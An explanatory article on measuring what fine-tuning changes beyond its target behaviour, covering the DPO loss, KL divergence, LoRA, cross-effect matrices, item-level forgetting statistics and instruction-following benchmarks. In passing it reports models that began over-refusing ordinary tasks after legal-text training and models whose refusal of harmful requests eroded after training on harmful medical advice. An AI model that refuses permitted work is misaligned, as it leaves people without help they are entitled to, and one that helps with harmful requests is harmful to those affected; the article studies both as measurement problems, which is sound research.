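# Measuring what a language model keeps when it is fine-tuned on one behaviour

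## Preference tuning and the question of what else it changes

Suppose a developer needs a small language model, with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to return valid JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. She uses preference tuning, which means she collects two answers to each of a few thousand requests, one well formed and one broken, and trains the model to favour the well-formed one. The training works, and a program can now read the model's output. Before the training, the model also answered French questions in French, declined to help with making weapons, and got most schoolbook arithmetic right. Those abilities depend on the same parameters, so she wants to know whether the model still has them.

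Researchers usually check for other changes by running a few standard benchmarks before and after tuning. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports such a check for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model tuned to write code in a specialist language. General knowledge fell from 76.5% to 73.9%, arithmetic from 92.0% to 90.5% and Python coding from 63.4% to 62.8%, and the paper concludes that its training method prevented forgetting. That may be right for those three skills, but the benchmarks did not test French or refusals. The arithmetic test also had only 200 problems, so the drop there amounts to three problems.

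A check of this kind can miss large changes. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal text. After training, its scores rose by 0.4% on a hard knowledge test and 0.7% on instruction following, but its performance in other languages dropped by 16.4%.

### The stages of training

A model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. The pretrained model does little besides continue text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large pretrained Llama model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It writes George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties.

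Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example responses token by token and picks up the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning follows. It uses pairs of whole responses, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to produce. Lambert says it mostly changes style, with a smaller gain in ability. The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and the model is rewarded for those that pass. This method suits maths problems with known solutions and JSON, which a parser either accepts or rejects.

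Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, used about a million examples for SFT, about a million preference pairs, and only about 10,000 prompts for RLVR. Other recipes repeat or reorder the stages. Lambert notes that much fine-tuning for applications starts from a released model that has already been through most of these stages. The refusals at risk in the JSON case would then come from someone else's tuning, often on data the developer cannot see.

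### The DPO loss and one pair worked through

Building preference pairs for a single behaviour is fairly mechanical. *TLPO* (2026), a paper on models that switch to the wrong language partway through an answer, describes sampling 16 answers per prompt from the model and pairing one that stayed in the right language with one that did not. If the behaviour is producing valid JSON, a parser can sort the answers.

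Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method that most of the experiments on this subject use. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate model to score answers. Its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l))\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

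Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the dispreferred one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs. The model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to the whole response $y$ after the prompt. The reference model, a frozen copy from before training, assigns it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. So $\Delta(y)$ is how much training has raised or lowered the log-probability of $y$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses.

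In this example, a prompt asks for the population of Paris as JSON. The preferred answer is a bare JSON object. The dispreferred answer puts "Sure! Here you go:" before the same object, which breaks the parser. The table gives invented log-probabilities for both answers at the start of training and after each of two possible training runs.

| | Log-probability, bare JSON | Log-probability, chatty answer | Loss, β = 0.1 | Loss, β = 0.5 |
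|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (same as reference) | −12 | −9 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | −10 | −12 | 0.474 | 0.079 |
| Outcome B | −14 | −16 | 0.474 | 0.079 |

At the start, the model is about 20 times more likely to give the chatty answer ($e^{3}\approx 20$). This doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on how much the model has changed from the reference. The model hasn't changed yet, so $\Delta$ is 0 for both answers and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. The loss would also be 0.693 for a pair that the model already ordered correctly, so DPO keeps training the model on behaviour that needed no correction.

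In outcome A, the JSON answer has gained 2 and the chatty one has lost 3, a gap of 5. With β at 0.1, the number inside σ is 0.5, and this pair still pushes on the parameters with about 76% of its starting strength. With β at 0.5, the number is 2.5 and the push has fallen to about 15%. The model can therefore stop nearer the reference when β is large than when it is small. With β at 0.1, the gap would have to reach 25 to bring the loss down to 0.079.

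Outcome B has the same loss, but the JSON answer is now about seven times less likely than it was at the start. The loss is unchanged because the probability of the chatty answer has fallen by a larger factor. Lambert reports that DPO tends to lower both probabilities in practice. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to outputs that appear in neither half of any pair. This is one way that training on JSON could disturb other behaviour, though how much it matters in practice is unsettled.

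### KL divergence, on-policy training and LoRA

The coefficient β comes from an older objective, which rewards good answers and charges the model for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$$

The reward $r$ scores an answer. The second term is KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another: $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum P \log (P/Q)$, summed over every possible output. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two next tokens and the tuned model splits it 90 to 10, the divergence of the tuned model from the reference is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a true distance, though researchers often call it one.

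Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that objective, $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. They solve it for $r$ and substitute the result into a standard model of preference, in which the chance that a judge picks $y_w$ over $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Both answers share a prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, which gives the DPO loss.

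On any prompt where every answer gets the same reward, the ideal tuned model is identical to the reference. If the reward concerns only JSON, French conversation should not change at all. But the model the developer actually trains can differ from this ideal, because she adjusts shared parameters on a few thousand pairs, all of them about JSON. The loss doesn't measure what happens on French prompts, so she has to test whether the model's French has changed.

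On-policy training means that the model learns from responses it generates during training. RLVR is on-policy, but ordinary DPO is not, because its pairs exist before training begins. Even pairs sampled from the starting model become less representative of the model's responses as it changes. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also requires the model that generates the data to be the one being optimised. Others use the term more loosely. Lambert, for example, applies it to the Tülu 3 pairs, only some of which came from the model being trained.

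Low-rank adaptation, described in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to each layer. A 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix holds about 4.2 million numbers, while two rank-16 matrices whose product has the same shape hold 65,536 in total. On GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* cites a finding that a well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute.

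Freezing a model's original weights doesn't guarantee that its old abilities survive, because its output depends on the frozen and added weights together. When Thede and colleagues raised the rank of the added weights, their models learned more law but also forgot more of everything else.

### Retention, control, and the difference between "can" and "does"

In the developer's case, valid JSON is the *target behaviour*, the one she wants training to change. Her model's French and arithmetic are *off-target capabilities*, things the model could already do and that she did not set out to alter. She hopes for *selective retention*, in which the JSON improves and the rest stays as it was. *Selective control* is a stronger notion, the ability to choose which behaviour training changes and which it leaves alone. If the model's French happened to survive one run, she has retention, but to claim control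 she would need to be able to pick a different target and different capabilities to protect on another run, and get that result too.

Refusals fit awkwardly into this scheme, because the worry there is less about what the model can do than about what it does. A capability is what a model can do when asked; a tendency is how often it does something unprompted or when it has a choice. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. More capability never hurts, so they model success as a curve that only rises, $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task and $a$ the steepness of the curve. For a tendency they multiply two such curves,

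$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\;\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)),$$

with $\theta$ now the strength of the tendency. Success is likely only between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. Refusal behaves like this. A model with too little of it helps with weapons, and one with too much resembles the early chat models that Lambert describes, which declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. A higher refusal rate after JSON training is therefore not automatically good news.

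The distinction matters just as much for French, because a model that stops answering in French may still know it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, examined Qwen3-8B at moments when a token in the wrong language was a candidate. The wrong-language token was the model's top choice 56.74% of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time. The result shows that a model can produce the wrong language while the right one is still among its top choices. It does not settle what JSON training does, because this was a released model that nobody had tuned for the experiment.

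Conversely, a tendency can change almost completely while test scores barely change. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained several models to reason in Greek. Before training, none of 1,000 written-out chains of reasoning was in Greek, even when the question was. Afterwards, about 98% were in the language of the question. On their Greek test, accuracy was 76.5 for the best of 15 training runs and 77.2 for the model before this training.

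In the study by Thede and colleagues, SFT on legal text lowered the Gemma models' scores for knowledge and skills by 11.3%. Their tendency to attempt tasks with missing information fell by 54.9%, because they had started to refuse. Since ability and tendency can change by such different amounts, a developer who wants to know whether a model has kept its French needs at least two tests, one that asks a question in French and checks which language the model answers in, and one that explicitly tells the model to answer in French.

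### Two ways for targeted training to go wrong

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour it was not meant to change. A model trained to answer in JSON may respond to a request for a poem with a JSON object, or get worse at arithmetic. When training for safety or human preferences reduces general ability, researchers call the loss an alignment tax. Estimates of the loss vary widely. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average fall of 33.2 percentage points in general capabilities after SFT. Thede and colleagues, who measure change relative to the original model and use a different set of tests, found an average fall of 12.66% after SFT and 2.71% after DPO under matched training conditions. The two papers' figures can't be compared directly, but the second paper's results suggest that a developer who uses DPO has less loss to correct than one who uses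 SFT.

Training can also change behaviour only on cases like the training data. For example, a model might return clean JSON for requests worded like the developer's own but go back to chatty answers when the request is in French. A test set drawn from the same source as the training pairs would not reveal this. Lambert describes an example from Chu and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to follow written directions through city streets using compass directions, then tested it with left and right. Reinforcement learning raised per-step accuracy on the switched version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it from 80.8% to 1.3%. The SFT model had learned something narrow and, in doing so, lost a skill it began with, so the two failures can occur together.

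### Why researchers use small models

Most controlled experiments on these questions use small models, meaning up to about 4 billion parameters, mainly because of cost. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They calculate that, with this much noise, detecting a 6.3-point difference between two recipes would take about 11 runs of each, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40 of each. They could not afford either. Their models have 20 to 36 billion parameters in total and use about 4 billion for any one token. Dozens of repeats are more feasible with a 2-billion-parameter model.

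Many developers fine-tune small models, so results from them apply directly to models in use. A few small models also come with public sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's internal activity as a handful of recognisable features. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used one such model, Gemma-2-2B, in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*.

It is less clear how far the results apply to larger models. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) argues that a small model pretrained on a lot of text may be close to full, so that it can store new information only by overwriting old information. If so, results from small models would overstate the problem in larger ones. Thede and colleagues compared models from 4 to 80 billion parameters and found no consistent effect of size overall, though some losses, such as less complete answers and less accurate citations, occurred mainly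 in the smaller models.

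## How retention is measured

To find out what training changed, a developer can give the model the same questions before and after training. Some questions test the target behaviour, which should change, and the rest test capabilities that should not. The prompts, sampling settings and scoring have to be the same both times, because otherwise a change in the test can look like a change in the model.

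A change in how a model formats its answers can be scored as a loss of ability. Suppose the arithmetic test is multiple choice, and a script looks for a last line such as "Answer: B". A model newly trained to reply in JSON may put the right letter inside a JSON object, and the script will mark it wrong. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found this problem with programming models, some of which assigned the correct answer to a variable and then printed it. When they had a second language model read the outputs, the most extreme losses shrank but the overall trends stayed the same.

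Measured retention also depends on the model's settings during testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. The paper then tested whether the model would decline resources or access that its task didn't need. With reasoning switched on, the model declined 1.2 points less often than a copy trained only on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30.4 points lower. Someone who tested only with reasoning on, the default setting, would have concluded that this tendency had survived.

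### The cross-effect matrix

To build a cross-effect matrix, the developer trains a separate copy of the starting model on each behaviour and gives every copy the same full set of tests. Each row is a trained behaviour, each column is a tested behaviour, and each cell is the change from the starting model in percentage points. The numbers here are invented.

| Trained on | Valid JSON | French questions answered in French | Harmful requests refused | Positive tone |
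|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | **+31** | −6 | −1 | −9 |
| French | −2 | **+24** | −3 | 0 |
| Refusal | −4 | −1 | **+18** | −12 |
| Positive tone | +5 | +8 | −13 | **+35** |

The diagonal, in bold, shows whether each round of training worked. It should be read first because a model that learned nothing has had little reason to forget anything, so a row with a diagonal near zero is weak evidence about side effects. All four rounds worked here. The JSON row shows that the JSON training also made the model less likely to answer in French and much less cheerful.

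Each column shows which kinds of training put a capability at risk. Refusals barely fell after the JSON and French training but fell by 13 points after training for a positive tone. A developer who cares most about refusals would want to see that column before fine-tuning a model.

In the table, JSON training made the tone less positive by 9 points, while training for a positive tone raised valid JSON by 5 points, so each direction needs its own test. The refusal column covers only harmful requests, so the developer would need another column for harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses.

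With four behaviours, four training runs are enough to fill all sixteen cells, or twelve if each run is done three times. The same design works for steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights.

Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Donors and Recipients*, measured a far larger matrix. They trained nine models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters separately on each of 44 combinations of four tasks and 11 languages, then tested every trained model on all 44. With three repeats, this made 1,188 training runs. The effects were also asymmetric. Training on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, improved the other tasks the most, but TruthfulQA scores were the most fragile when models were trained on something else.

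### Why averages mislead

In the invented matrix, the three side effects of positive-tone training are +5, +8 and −13. Their average is zero, so reporting only the average would make the model look unchanged even though it had lost much of its safety training.

The average also hides losses in the real matrix, though to a lesser degree. Scores on combinations that Dymkiewicz and colleagues had not trained on rose by 0.89 points on average, but scores in 7% to 11% of the cells, depending on how closely they were related to the training data, fell by a point or more. Chance will have produced some of those falls, since a point is a small change on most tests.

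In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven tendencies. The overall score did not change, even though the self-interest score dropped by about 18 points. When Kaplan wrote new questions for the tendencies that had moved most, the drop was 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal, because chance has probably inflated the largest change in a matrix of results. That change needs a fresh test before anyone relies on its size.

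An average can also hide changes inside a single cell, because a model may lose some answers and gain others on the same test.

### Item flips and the correction for guessing

Harmon and colleagues therefore compare answers question by question. On a test of $N$ questions, they define forgetting, $F$, and backward transfer, $BT$, as

$$F = \frac{\text{right before, wrong after}}{N}, \qquad BT = \frac{\text{wrong before, right after}}{N}.$$

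The change in accuracy is $BT - F$, so accuracy can stay the same even when both are large. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right before training and 600 right afterwards, but 120 of the original 600 are now wrong and 120 others are now right. Accuracy is still 60%, but $F$ and $BT$ are both 12%. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026) reports the same pattern on a smaller scale in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which lost 3.56% of items and gained 3.61%.

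Whether such a swap matters depends on the questions. For arithmetic problems of similar difficulty, solving one may be about as good as solving another. Harmon and colleagues argue that facts are different, because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

Some flips have nothing to do with knowledge. With four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, and a lucky guess before training can become an unlucky one afterwards. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. If its accuracy is $a$, the share of questions it got right by luck is

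$$x = \frac{1-a}{k-1}.$$

In the example, 400 questions were wrong. Guesses on four options are wrong three times in four, so the model must have guessed on about 533 questions and got 133 of them right. That leaves 467 that it knew. The correction then multiplies the share right by luck before training by the share wrong after training, and subtracts the product from $F$:

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}) = 0.133 \times 0.40 = 5.3\%, \qquad F_{\text{true}} = 12\% - 5.3\% = 6.7\%.$$

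The model had learned only 46.7% of the answers before fine-tuning, so it has lost about a seventh of them. The correction for $BT$ works the same way and also gives 6.7% here.

The paper illustrates the correction with a fall from 80% to 70% on a four-option test, and says that raw forgetting of 10% becomes about 6%. Its formula, which is safer to rely on than this example, gives 8%. The share of answers right by luck is 6.7%, and the formula subtracts 30% of that, or 2 points, from the raw 10%.

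However, the formula assumes that the questions a model guesses on after training are unrelated to the ones it guessed on before. In practice, a model will often be unsure of the same questions both times. If it guessed again on exactly the same 533 questions, it would get three quarters of the 133 lucky ones wrong. That is 100 lost items, or 10 points of apparent forgetting with no change in knowledge, which leaves only 2 of the original 12 points to explain.

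A smaller problem arises when researchers average many tests. Harmon and colleagues set negative values of $F_{\text{true}}$ to zero because the amount a model forgets can't be negative. But noise pushes some results up and others down, so raising only the negative ones to zero leaves the average above zero even when the model has forgotten nothing.

As Harmon and colleagues point out, a positive $F_{\text{true}}$ also shows only that the model no longer produces the knowledge in response to the prompt, and the model may still have it.

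### Running the untrained model twice

A more direct way to count the items that flip by chance is to run the untrained model twice and compare the answers. Language models usually choose each token with some randomness, so two runs of the same weights give different answers. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, warns that one model's results can differ between runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

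Sampling alone can flip many answers between two runs of an unchanged model. If the model has probability $p$ of getting a question right, it will be right on the first run and wrong on the second with probability $p(1-p)$. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The average of $p(1-p)$ is then one sixth, so about 17% of items would go from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. Most real tests contain more questions that the model nearly always gets right, which lowers the figure, but sampling could easily account for most of the 12% in the earlier example.

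Suppose the developer runs her model twice before fine-tuning, and 9% of items are lost and 9% gained between runs. Then only about 3 of the 12 points of forgetting exceed what sampling produces. This comparison needs no assumption about how the model guesses, but it can miss consistent guesses. A model that picks option C whenever it is unsure will pick C in both runs, and training might switch it to B. Comparing the trained model with a copy given some harmless training can catch this.

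Harmon and colleagues ran every test at least three times. To check their correction, they also tried counting an item as lost only if the model got it right in two runs before training and wrong in two runs after. The overall trends were the same.

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. Miller advises against setting it to zero, because this changes the behaviour that the developer set out to measure and can make scores depend more on which questions happen to be in the test.

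### Paired error

For example, a model might score around 70% on a test of 1,000 questions. If, after training, it misses 60 questions it used to get right and gets 40 right that it used to miss, its accuracy has fallen by 2 percentage points. To judge whether the fall is real, the developer needs its standard error, which is roughly how much the measured fall would typically vary if she drew another 1,000 questions of the same kind.

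If she treats the two runs as independent, each has a variance of $0.7 \times 0.3$ per question, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 2.0 \text{ points}.$$

But both runs used the same questions, and on 900 of them nothing changed. Miller recommends working from the difference on each question instead. When answers are simply right or wrong, his formula comes down to

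$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{F + BT - (BT-F)^2}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.06 + 0.04 - 0.0004}{1000}} \approx 1.0 \text{ point}.$$

A quick estimate of the standard error is the square root of the number of flips, divided by the number of questions, which here is 10/1,000, or 1 percentage point. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −6 to +2 points on the first calculation, and from about −4 to just below zero on the second.

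Even the second case is borderline. If training had no effect, each of the 100 flips would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur about 6% of the time. The specialist-code model described earlier, whose arithmetic score fell by three problems in 200, gives much weaker evidence. If those three were the only flips, they would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time, and any further flips would weaken the evidence more.

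MGSM, a multilingual test of school maths, has 250 problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. A model that can't solve a problem in French will often fail it in German too, so the questions aren't 2,500 independent pieces of evidence. Miller found that allowing for this nearly doubled the standard error of a model's overall score, from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of error. Prediction noise comes from the model answering the same question differently each time, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only prediction noise. Wang found that this was usually the larger source of error when comparing two models on the same questions, so averaging is often worthwhile. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, two models that each solve about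 half would have to differ by 11 points for a simple comparison to be significant. Comparing them question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging several answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Statistical uncertainty matters even more for claims of retention than for claims of loss. Failing to find a significant fall doesn't show that a capability survived, because the test may have been too small to detect one. Kaplan reports the minimum detectable change, which is the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time and equals 2.8 standard errors. With a standard error of 1 point, it is 2.8 points, and halving it takes four times as many questions.

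The other is a limit on how large the true change is likely to be. If the measured change is −0.5 points with a standard error of 1, the 90% interval runs from −2.1 to +1.1, so the developer can say that any change is probably no larger than 2.1 points and decide whether that is small enough. Kaplan's test of harmful requests had only 35 questions and could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points, so finding no change would have been weak evidence that the model still refused as often as before.

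A matrix also involves many comparisons, which makes false alarms more likely. If twelve off-diagonal cells are independent and each is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. Kaplan checked the false-alarm rate by comparing two samples from each of 40 model set-ups, where the true difference was zero. On self-interest, two of the 40 comparisons were significant, the number expected by chance.

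### Training seeds

The standard error above applies to one trained model and doesn't include variation between training runs. Each run depends on a random seed, a number that sets random choices such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any added weights. Different seeds can produce noticeably different models from the same data.

Training runs that differ only in their random seed sometimes get visibly different scores, as in the Greek runs described earlier, but they can also get similar scores while giving different answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, trained RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, five times on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the five accuracies differed by well under a percentage point, but two runs disagreed on about 5% of the questions.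 On a test of word meanings, pairs of runs disagreed on 21%. A flipped answer after one round of training may therefore be due to the seed rather than the behaviour the developer trained.

Suppose she trains on JSON with three seeds, and the model's French score changes by +1, −2 and −5 points. The mean is −2, as in the earlier example, but the standard error across seeds is about 1.7 points. With only three runs, the 95% interval is roughly −9 to +5. She needs more runs to narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the training and more test questions would barely help.

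### Gain, retention and choosing between settings

Most developers train several versions with different settings and then have to choose one. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, score each version on two quantities:

$$\Delta_L = A_{\text{target}}^{\text{after}} - A_{\text{target}}^{\text{before}}, \qquad \Delta_R = A_{\text{prior}}^{\text{after}} - A_{\text{prior}}^{\text{before}}.$$

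The gain, $\Delta_L$, is the rise in accuracy on the target. The retention change, $\Delta_R$, is the change in average accuracy over a set of earlier capabilities, and it is negative when that average falls.

$\Delta_R$ is a net figure, so gains can offset losses. To avoid this, Cho and colleagues also measure retained accuracy, the share of initially correct answers that are still correct after training. It equals $1 - F/a_{\text{pre}}$. In the example where accuracy stayed at 60% and 12% of items were lost, $\Delta_R$ is zero and retained accuracy is 80%. Sampling alone keeps retained accuracy below 100%. If the untrained model loses 9% of items on a rerun, its retained accuracy is 85%, and the 80% should be compared with that figure.

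Other papers use different units. Thede and colleagues report change relative to the original score, so they would count a fall from 50% to 45% as a 10% loss, while Joshi and colleagues would count it as a 5-point loss. Papers also define the same label differently. Thede and colleagues call a relative fall of 5% to 10% moderate, while Harmon and colleagues call forgetting moderate when between 10% and 20% of all items are lost.

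Joshi and colleagues suggest two ways to choose a version. One is to take the highest sum, $\Delta_L + \Delta_R$. The other is to set a limit on the acceptable loss and take the most gain within it. These invented results show how the choice can differ:

| Version | Gain on target | Change in earlier capabilities | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | +20 | −1 | 19 |
| Medium learning rate | +26 | −4 | 22 |
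| High learning rate | +28 | −12 | 16 |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A developer who looked only at the target would choose the high rate, losing 8 points of earlier ability for the last 2 points of gain. If she went by the sum, she would choose the medium rate, and if she limited losses to 2 points, she would choose the low one.

The sum counts a point of gain on one task as equal to a point of average loss across all the others, a value judgement that not everyone will share. It can also hide a large loss in one category, because it uses an average. Joshi and colleagues average over nine categories, so a 27-point drop in refusals alone would lower $\Delta_R$ by only 3. A developer who needs to keep a particular capability could set a separate limit for it. Whichever rule she uses, she should choose a version of the model using one set of questions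 and report its results on another, since the best score among many versions will be partly due to luck.

Methods must be compared at equal gain. Suppose one method raises the rate of valid JSON by 10 points and loses 1 point elsewhere, while a second raises it by 26 and loses 4. The first may have lost less only because it trained the model less. At a learning rate of zero, any method has perfect retention. In one of Joshi and colleagues' experiments, two settings of the same method, SFT, were 1.03 points apart in gain and 9.27 points apart in retention. Someone who ran each method at a single setting could easily mistake a gap like that for a difference between methods.

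It is fairer to run each method at several settings, plot loss against gain, and compare losses where the gains match. The model must have room to improve on the target behaviour. If it already returns valid JSON 98% of the time, every method will show a small gain and probably a small loss, and the comparison will provide little information about either.

### Conditions for claiming selective control

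A developer can claim selective control over a behaviour if five things are true:

1. The target behaviour changes, including on prompts unlike the training data.
2. Close relatives of the target stay within a limit that she set beforehand.
3. Capabilities in other domains stay within such a limit too.
4. An arbitrary intervention of equal size does not have the same effect.
5. The result repeats across training seeds.

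Tasks closely related to the trained one are usually a harder test than distant domains. For a model trained on JSON, they might include YAML (another data format), bulleted lists, and requests for plain prose. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) compares 12 kinds of harmful training data across 12 tests and reports that the largest side effects were usually on tests that shared the trained task. In the study by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, training on a task in one language gave the other languages about 62% of the improvement that direct training gave. A JSON-trained model that can still do arithmetic may therefore have passed only the easier tests.

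The spillover in that second study was mostly helpful, but it would still count against a claim of control. If JSON training also improves YAML, for example, the developer gets a benefit she didn't choose. She also has to decide in advance which neighbouring behaviours count as part of the target. Handling JSON requests written in French presumably does.

The fourth condition rules out the possibility that almost any change to the model would have had the same effect. Fine-tuning on short answers of any kind might stop a model from opening with "Sure! Here you go:", which would raise the share of outputs that are valid JSON even if the preference pairs had nothing to do with JSON. One control is to train a second model on the same prompts and answers, with the preferred answer in each pair chosen at random, until its KL divergence from the reference model matches that of the first.

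As a control, Kaplan trained a copy of the model on correct answers to the same 6,000 medical questions. The original model refused 87.1% of harmful requests, the copy trained on correct advice refused 78.6%, and the copy trained on harmful advice refused 62.3%. Without this control, a reader would attribute the whole 24.8-point fall to the harmful content. About a third of the fall also appeared after harmless training, although that part could be noise because the test had only 35 questions.

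Researchers can match the size of a change more exactly when they alter a model's weights or internal activity directly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes setting 1,000 chosen weights to zero and comparing the result with zeroing 1,000 others of similar magnitude from the same matrices. For steering, *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) compares the direction being tested with twenty random directions scaled to the same length. In *DV-Lens* (2026), changes to selected columns of the weights succeeded 30.82% of the time on average, compared with 3.13% for random columns of similar size. That comparison used only one random draw per setting.

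Random changes are a fairly lenient control, because many of them may barely affect any behaviour. Training on a different behaviour is a stricter control, and the other rows of a cross-effect matrix already provide it. If French training had raised valid JSON by 30 points, the +31 in the JSON row would no longer be evidence of an effect specific to the JSON pairs.

Selective control means choosing which capability changes, so the French row has to meet the same five conditions too. In that row, JSON is one of the capabilities that must stay the same.

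## Benchmarks for instruction following, languages, safety, sentiment and general ability

Every column of a cross-effect matrix needs a test, and most developers take theirs from published benchmarks. Researchers built nearly all of these to compare different models. A weakness that barely affects such a ranking can ruin a developer's comparison of a model with its own earlier version. For example, it doesn't matter that a scoring script can't read JSON if every model on the leaderboard writes ordinary prose.

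### Instruction following

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a short program can check. One prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with an instruction to answer in fewer than 487 words. The 25 types of instruction include using a set number of bullet points, avoiding commas, answering in a named language and putting the whole output in JSON. The program checks only whether the response follows the instruction, so a short answer that names the wrong builder still passes.

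A prompt can carry up to three instructions. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of instructions that the model follows, while prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it follows every instruction. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.57% at instruction level and 76.89% at prompt level. The same damage can look worse at prompt level, since a model with an independent 90% chance of following each instruction follows all three in a prompt only 73% of the time.

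Both figures use strict scoring, in which the program checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks the response after removing its first line, its last line and the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, in every combination. The response passes if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes. Loose scoring therefore accepts correct answers that fail strict scoring only because they begin with a line of pleasantries. It also accepts some wrong answers, such as one that meets a word limit only after the program deletes its first line.

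The choice between strict and loose scoring matters for the developer who is training on JSON. If her untrained model puts "Sure! Here you go:" on a line of its own, loose scoring removes that line and the model already passes, so training seems to achieve very little. Strict scoring suits her target behaviour. For any other change, comparing the two scores shows how much of it is only in the text around the answer.

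JSON is also one of the 25 instruction types in IFEval, so she should report scores by type instead of a single average. Many developers also train on IFEval's own kinds of instruction. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that models as small as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% by 2025, and argues that most models had overfitted to this short list of types. A stable IFEval score may then show only that the model still follows a few kinds of instruction it has practised heavily.

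Their alternative, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions or making every *N*th word French. Tülu 3, at 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model scored 74.7 and 31.3. Low scores also make retention hard to measure, because a model that passes 29% of 300 prompts has only 87 passes to lose, and a small model may have far fewer.

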